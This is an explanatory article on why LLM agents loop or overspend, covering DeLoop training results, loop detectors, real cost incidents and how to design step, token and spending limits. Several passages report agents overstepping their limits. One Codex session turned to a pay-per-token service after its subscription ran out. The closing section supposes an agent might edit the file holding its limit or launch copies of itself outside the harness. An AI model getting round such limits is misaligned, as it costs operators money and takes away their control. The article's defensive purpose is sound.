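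A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent solves more tasks. A blocker can do this by refusing to run a repeated call and returning the earlier result with a warning. With the blocker on, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that executed a looping action fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%.

This shows that running the duplicate calls wasn't what made the agent fail. The wasted turns may still have done harm, because the agent had to write each call before the software could refuse it. The blocker didn't make the agent less likely to propose repeated calls. It proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. It also used slightly more tokens per task with the blocker, 24,900 compared with 23,900.

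The sampling changes that help against loops in text didn't reduce them here. A temperature of 0.7 raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 63.3%, and a multiplicative repetition penalty of 1.2 raised it to 65.7%. Yet the agent solved about 29% of tasks with either setting, a gain of about 12 tasks out of 300. The gain comes from a single run and could be chance, but it is another sign that more looping doesn't always mean more failures.

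### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop trains the model to choose differently at the point where it would repeat itself. It searches the agent's own runs for looping actions and pairs each one with the first later action that is different and not a loop. In the server-grid run, the repeated search becomes the rejected action and marking the server as visited becomes the chosen one. Both share the history from just before the repeated search.

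Nobody has to label the pairs or know the right answer to the task. Of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed. But a loop that continues until the run ends produces no pair, so the training data includes only loops the agent eventually left.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. Let c be the change in the log-probability of the chosen action since training began, and r the change for the rejected one. The loss is:

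log(1 + e^(−0.05 × (c − r)))

At the start, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. In one training run, the chosen action's average log-probability fell from −44.0 to −51.1, so c was −7.1. The looping action's fell from −40.6 to −132.6, so r was −92.0. The difference, c − r, is 84.9, which lowers the loss to about 0.014. All of the improvement came from making the looping action less likely, because the chosen action also became slightly less likely, which on its own would have raised the loss.

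The trained model's behaviour fits these numbers. Chen and colleagues took 250 points where the untrained agent had looped. At each point, they had each model choose one action by greedy decoding.

| Next action | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the looping action | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| Take the recorded way out of the loop | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Declare the task finished | 3.6% | 24.0% |

After training, the agent often stopped instead of finding the recorded way out of a loop, which it had not become better at doing. This suggests that many of the loops happened because the agent continued past the point where it should have finished. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, the trained agent answered within four actions on average. Both the trained and untrained agents solved 30.1% of their attempts at these tasks, but the trained agent used 2.7 actions per attempt, compared with 13.0 for the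 untrained agent.

An agent that stops sooner to avoid loops may stop before it solves the task. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 actions per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues prove that if an agent can't tell new actions from repeats, limiting its repeats also limits how many actions it can take. Suppose that after the agent's history has been shortened, each action has at least a 10% chance of being a repeat. If the agent averages no more than half a repeat per task, it can average no more than 0.5/0.1 = 5 actions. To lower its loop rate further, it has to take fewer actions or learn to recognize its repeats.

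The recommended training seems to teach agents to avoid some loops. Among the sixth to tenth actions in a run, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%, so shorter runs can't explain all of the improvement. The next table gives the overall results for five models with summarized histories.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before → after | Tasks solved, before → after | Actions per task, before → after |
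|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

With most of their loops removed, the two 8B models took far fewer actions but solved few extra tasks, so loops probably weren't the main reason they failed. The larger gains in the other models could mean that loops had caused some of their failures. But when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the 8B model's pairs, its loop rate fell even further, to 9.3%, and it solved 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before training. The gain in solved tasks seems to depend on what the model learns to do instead of looping.

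A control experiment shows that the choice of training pairs matters. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the untrained agent looped in 66.1% of runs. It looped in 9.4% after training on about 1,000 pairs built around loops, but in 69.5% after a similar amount of training on random pairs of actions from its runs.

Results vary on other kinds of tasks. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on extra pairs from other environments looped on 1.2% of 830 web-research questions, down from 22.4%, and its accuracy stayed the same. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the loop rate fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

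Training and blocking also work together. With both, Qwen3-8B executed a looping action in 1.3% of tasks and solved 27.7%, though these figures come from a single run.

### When agents overspend in practice

Several people and companies have described agents that used far more resources than intended. Like the forum posts about looping models, these accounts show what can happen but not how often. The classification below is approximate because some accounts leave out details of what the agent did.

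| Incident | Cost | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Codex repeats its steps for nine hours | A week's usage allowance | Repetition |
| An accounting agent meets a corrupted record | About $50,000 | Retrying after an error |
| A program written by Google's AI Studio keeps calling a paid service | No figure given | Retrying after an error |
| Codex writes a program that uses a paid service | $453 in a day | Growth in scope |
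| An agent sets up servers to index a hobby network | $6,531.30 | Growth in scope |
| A chief executive codes with an agent over a weekend | $1,000 | Growth in scope |

The clearest case of repetition comes from *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The user checked on Codex in the morning and found it had apparently spent about nine hours planning or performing the same steps. It had used the entire weekly allowance without finishing the task. The user suspected that Codex had lost track of its progress after shortening its history several times. The experiments on deleted records show that this can happen, but one user's post isn't enough to establish that it happened here.

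If Codex was running identical commands and getting identical results, a harness that compared them could have ended the run early. An exact comparison would have missed the loop if Codex was rewording its plan or making slightly different edits each time.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes the accounting case. Pogorelec (2026) covered it in the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live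 transactions.

These figures work out to more than four calls a second and about $3.30 per call. At the invented price of $10 per million tokens, $3.30 would buy 330,000 tokens, so these can't have been short, cheap retries. The agent may have run many calls at once or used an expensive service other than a language model. Churchill names neither the service nor the company, so the numbers are hard to check.

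The run resembles what *When Agents Do Not Stop* calls an infinite agentic loop, in which results can keep leading to new calls without an effective limit. Detecting identical calls might not have stopped it, because an agent trying to fix an error is likely to change something each time. Counting consecutive errors would have had a better chance. According to *Harness Engineering*, the open coding agent OpenHands already checks for repeated errors separately from repeated results.

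A retry loop can also be in a program that an agent writes. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code*, a user of Google's AI Studio reported running code exactly as its agent had produced it in June 2026. When a call to a paid service failed, the program kept retrying with no limit. The agent could have finished its own work normally, in which case a check on its tool calls would have found nothing unusual.

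The same blind spot appears in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, which reports that a Codex session reached the limit of the user's subscription and then wrote a program that used OpenAI's pay-per-token service instead, at a cost of $453 in one day. The user's card was charged $329.25 for three automatic top-ups, and the month closed at $812.47 despite a configured limit of $600. The user noticed the spending on the billing page, because Codex's own request log contained no pay-per-token calls. The author does not call this a malfunction. It counts as growth in scope because the agent found a new way to pay for more work after its original allowance ran out.

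*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how someone was billed $6,531.30 after asking an agent to index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent had access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and set up servers there for the scan. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours. The post, written from the hobbyists' side, also covers attempts to waste the agent's network traffic and trap it in pointless work, so some of the cost may have been caused deliberately.

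An operator watching only the bill might not have noticed in time. AWS records a server launch within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). The accounting agent did its damage in under an hour, so a similar delay would have hidden the entire incident while it was happening.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, interviewed Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, who had been coding with Claude over a weekend, including from his phone at dinner. His prepaid balance refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out, and unlike many of his staff, he had no spending limit that required approval. Jenkins blamed the waste on his choice of models and on conversations that drifted towards things he didn't want. A loop detector would not have caught the problem, because there was no runaway process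 and Jenkins had encouraged the agent along the way.

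## Setting limits that end an agent's run

An agent normally keeps running until its model replies without calling a tool. The model may never do so, just as it may never finish a single reply, so only a limit enforced outside the model can guarantee that the run ends.

An agent that is very likely to stop can still run for a very long time. An agent with a 1% chance of finishing after each step takes 100 steps on average. But about one run in 23,000 goes past 1,000 steps, and there is no maximum length that every run is certain to stay under.

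The context window doesn't limit how long an agent can run, because the harness can keep shortening the history. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does this automatically. The run would eventually end when the account ran out of money or the computer crashed, but most operators would rather stop it sooner.

### The halting problem

Ideally, software would stop only the runs that will never end, but no general method can identify these in advance for all computer programs. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the question of whether a program will finish is now called the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program finishes. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong either way,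 so it can't exist. Many programs are still easy to judge, such as one that counts to ten. A step limit also still works, because stopping a run after 500 steps requires no prediction, but nobody learns whether the run would have finished at step 501.

### Searching code for missing limits

Developers can check whether a limit covers every loop in an agent's code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* introduces IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for "infinite agentic loops" without running the code. It maps how model calls, tool calls and retries can lead to one another, then picks out circular paths that make costly calls or keep adding to the history. It checks whether an effective limit covers each path, not counting the model's own decision to stop. GPT-5.5 then filters out likely false alarms.

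The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects. It reported 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 of them by reading the code. The confirmed loops were in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the total. The true share is higher, because the researchers found seven more cases when they checked the alerts from two other methods. A confirmed case means that the code has no effective limit, whether or not anyone has seen the agent run away.

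One of the confirmed cases, a planning program called LiteRAG, requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it can parse the reply. It ignores parsing errors, so it would send the same request forever to a model that keeps using the wrong format. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again, so the history grows with every failure.

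A limit won't end an agent's run if it's set in the wrong place. For example, an agent with a maximum of ten turns can still run forever if an outer loop grades its answer and restarts the agent each time the answer fails.

IAL-Scan can also miss cases. It covers only Python and eight agent frameworks. Three runs on the same 264 projects found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases, because GPT-5.5's filtering varied. Codex found 50 in the same projects, but this comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 confirmed cases are the ones IAL-Scan had already found.

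### Would better models make limits unnecessary?

Better models will probably stop more reliably, but the model doesn't control every loop. In 28 of the 68 confirmed cases, a tool's results could keep causing retries, and in 26 the code relied on the model to end the loop. Some cases had several causes. If a validator rejects every plan because of a bug, even a perfect planner will keep receiving the same request.

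If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 never stops, it will have a runaway agent about every ten days. Without a limit, that agent keeps costing money until somebody notices. A reliable agent rarely reaches a generous limit, so setting one has almost no downside.

### Limits and long work

Tight limits can stop an agent before it finishes a long task, and agents can now do much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, on tasks with checkable answers.

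The 27 hours refers to the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent five times faster would need five to six hours, still far beyond many ordinary timeouts. A nine-hour run by a coding agent is therefore not by itself a sign of a loop.

Default limits can be much too low for complex programs. The LangGraph framework stops after 25 steps by default, and its developer, LangChain, warns that such programs can reach that limit without being in a loop.

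Long tasks can still have limits, but the limits need to be larger. METR limits the tokens and time in its own test runs, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. An operator can make a similar check by recording how many good runs reach the limit. Limits can also vary by task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a small agent-management tool that sets the turn limit based on the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed. A developer who knows the task better can override that limit.

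Suppose a task would cost $2,700 in a programmer's time and an agent usually completes it for $60. A limit of $200 allows more than three times the usual cost and still prevents a bill of $6,000.

### Choosing what to limit

Each type of limit catches some failures and misses others.

| Limit | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Endless retries, even if each one is different | One very expensive step |
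| Time | A command that never finishes | Thousands of fast paid calls |
| Tokens | Long replies and a growing history | Charges from other services |
| Money | Use of an expensive model | Charges the harness doesn't know about |
| Repeated calls | An agent that keeps getting the same result | Calls that change slightly, or work nobody wanted |

A one-hour time limit would have come too late for the accounting agent, but at the average price per call, a limit of 500 calls would have ended its run before it spent $1,700.

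A spending limit is closest to what most operators care about, but it's only as reliable as the harness's record of spending. Anthropic's SDK calculates spending from the tokens in the model's replies, so its cap wouldn't include the cost of a server that the agent rents.

Strands Agents, another toolkit, can limit the total input and output tokens in a run. This total grows faster than the number of steps, because each call sends the earlier history again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and nothing shortens it, n steps use about:

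1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes the whole history again every time, ten steps use 55,000 tokens and 100 steps use about 5 million. Doubling a large token limit therefore allows only about 40% more steps. The bill usually grows more slowly than the token count because providers charge less for repeated text they have cached.

Developers also need to check which limits are on. Anthropic's SDK can limit turns and spending, but it applies neither limit unless the developer sets it. Without either limit, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Anthropic recommends a spending limit as a default for agents in production.

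### Checks for stuck agents

A check for repeated calls can end a run long before it reaches a limit on steps or money. The coding agent OpenHands has such a check on by default. It examines everything since the user's last message and looks for five patterns:

- The same action gets the same result at least four times.
- The same action causes an error at least three times.
- The agent sends three or more messages in a row without making progress or hearing from the user.
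- Two actions, each with the same result every time, alternate for at least six cycles.
- The agent keeps getting errors because its context window is full.

When the check finds one of these, the harness can stop the run or try to correct the agent.

According to Chen and colleagues, the first rule requires four matches in a row. It would therefore have missed their server-grid agent, which ran the same search three times with other work in between. OpenHands also compares the reasoning that comes with each action, so an agent that explains the same command differently each time might avoid a match.

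OpenRouter offers a similar check, which is off by default. It compares only the inputs to a tool, and using other tools in between doesn't reset the count. It would have counted the repeated server searches, but it would also count the calls of an agent that checks on a running job every minute. Five identical calls made at once count as one, because the model hasn't yet seen a result. Developers can choose which inputs to compare, which helps when the model puts a new timestamp in every call.

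As the number of repeated calls rises, the software can record the repeat, block the call, use a stronger model for one turn or stop the run. Blocking alone may not be enough. OpenRouter warns that a model can keep retrying a blocked call forever, and when Chen and colleagues tested a blocker, the agent proposed repeated calls about as often as before.

### Alerts and ceilings

A limit ends the run itself, while an alert relies on someone to respond. The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute. If an alert had gone out at $1,000 and someone had taken 20 minutes to respond, the agent could have spent another $16,000. An alert would also have done little for the Codex user whose agent apparently looped overnight.

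Alerts work better for spending that is unusual but may be justified. An operator might set the alert slightly above a task's normal cost, and the ceiling at the most they are willing to lose if the run produces nothing.

Some settings sound like hard limits but don't work as hard limits, such as the $600 limit that a Codex user's bill exceeded, or Anthropic's advisory task budget. Spending can exceed even an enforced cap, because Anthropic's SDK counts the cost of a reply only after the reply arrives. A test run with a very low limit will show whether the limit ends the run and how far the run exceeds it.

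### Sharing limits between agents

Suppose an operator gives every agent a $5 spending limit. The first agent starts ten helpers, and each of those starts ten more. Together, the 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents can spend $555 without any agent exceeding its limit. If the last 100 helpers also start ten each, there are 1,111 agents, which can spend $5,555.

Dividing the original $5 equally among 111 agents would give each less than five cents, which may be too little for the helper with the hardest job. A shared budget, such as the spending cap in Anthropic's SDK, lets each agent use what it needs until the total runs out. Once spending reaches the cap, the agent can't start more helpers, and the software stops any still running in the background. Developers who track spending themselves should check that their figures include the helpers, because one of the SDK's usage figures covers only the main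 agent.

A shared budget can overshoot further when many agents run at once. If 111 agents are waiting for replies when spending reaches the cap, those replies may still add to the bill. At 32,000 tokens each and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would push spending about $35 past a $5 budget. Limiting how many agents can run at the same time reduces this risk.

Restarted runs should count towards the original run's limits. In a continuing session with Anthropic's SDK, if a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the turn count starts again for that message. The spending total carries over, but clearing the conversation resets it. A script that starts a new run whenever one stops could therefore make either limit useless.

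The harness may also not track a program that the agent wrote and left running, so the operator needs a limit on the account billed for the service.

### Stopping safely

The harness should save work during the run, because a run that hits a limit may never produce a final answer. OpenAI's agent toolkit raises an error when a run exceeds its turn limit. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reported that after this error they couldn't retrieve the final output or the last tool result, though the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. Catching the error and retrying produced the same error.

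A limit can make a finished task look like a failure. In an example from Anthropic, an agent takes three turns to run failing tests, read the code, and fix it so that the tests pass, then reports its success in a fourth. With a limit of three turns, the run would end with an error and no report, even though the code works. The SDK still returns a session ID, which lets the developer resume with the earlier history.

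Stopping an agent doesn't stop everything it has started. A rented server keeps adding to the bill, and an agent that was moving money may have taken it from one account without paying it into the other. Checking the limits between actions avoids cutting an action off halfway. Changes that belong together should take effect together or not at all, as they do in a database transaction. The harness can also keep a list of the servers and programs the agent has started, so that ordinary software can shut them down. The harness can't rely on the agent for this cleanup, because the agent may have no budget left.

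Before the run resumes, someone should check which actions took effect, because an agent that has lost the record of a payment may make the payment again.

For long tasks, asking a person whether to continue is often better than ending the run with an error. OpenAI's *Running agents* treats reaching a turn limit as a failure, but treats a request for human approval as a pause, after which the same run can continue. The person needs to see what the agent has spent, what it has finished and what it did most recently, because a looping agent and a productive one can make the same request for another $50. If nobody answers, the run should stay stopped.

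A limit can't be relied on to end a run if the agent can raise it, because stopping then depends on the model's output again. For example, a coding agent might edit the file that contains its limit, or start another copy of itself outside the harness. It may do this without a harmful goal, just to finish the task. When Anthropic's SDK blocks a tool call, Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue. Trying another approach is useful when a file is missing, but not when the obstacle is a spending limit, as with the Codex session that turned to a pay-per-token service.

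The limit on an agent's run should be set somewhere the agent has no permission to change, such as a separate program or the settings of the account that pays for the run. The agent's passwords and access keys shouldn't let it buy credit, open new accounts or change those settings. The agent can ask for a larger budget, but a person has to approve the increase.
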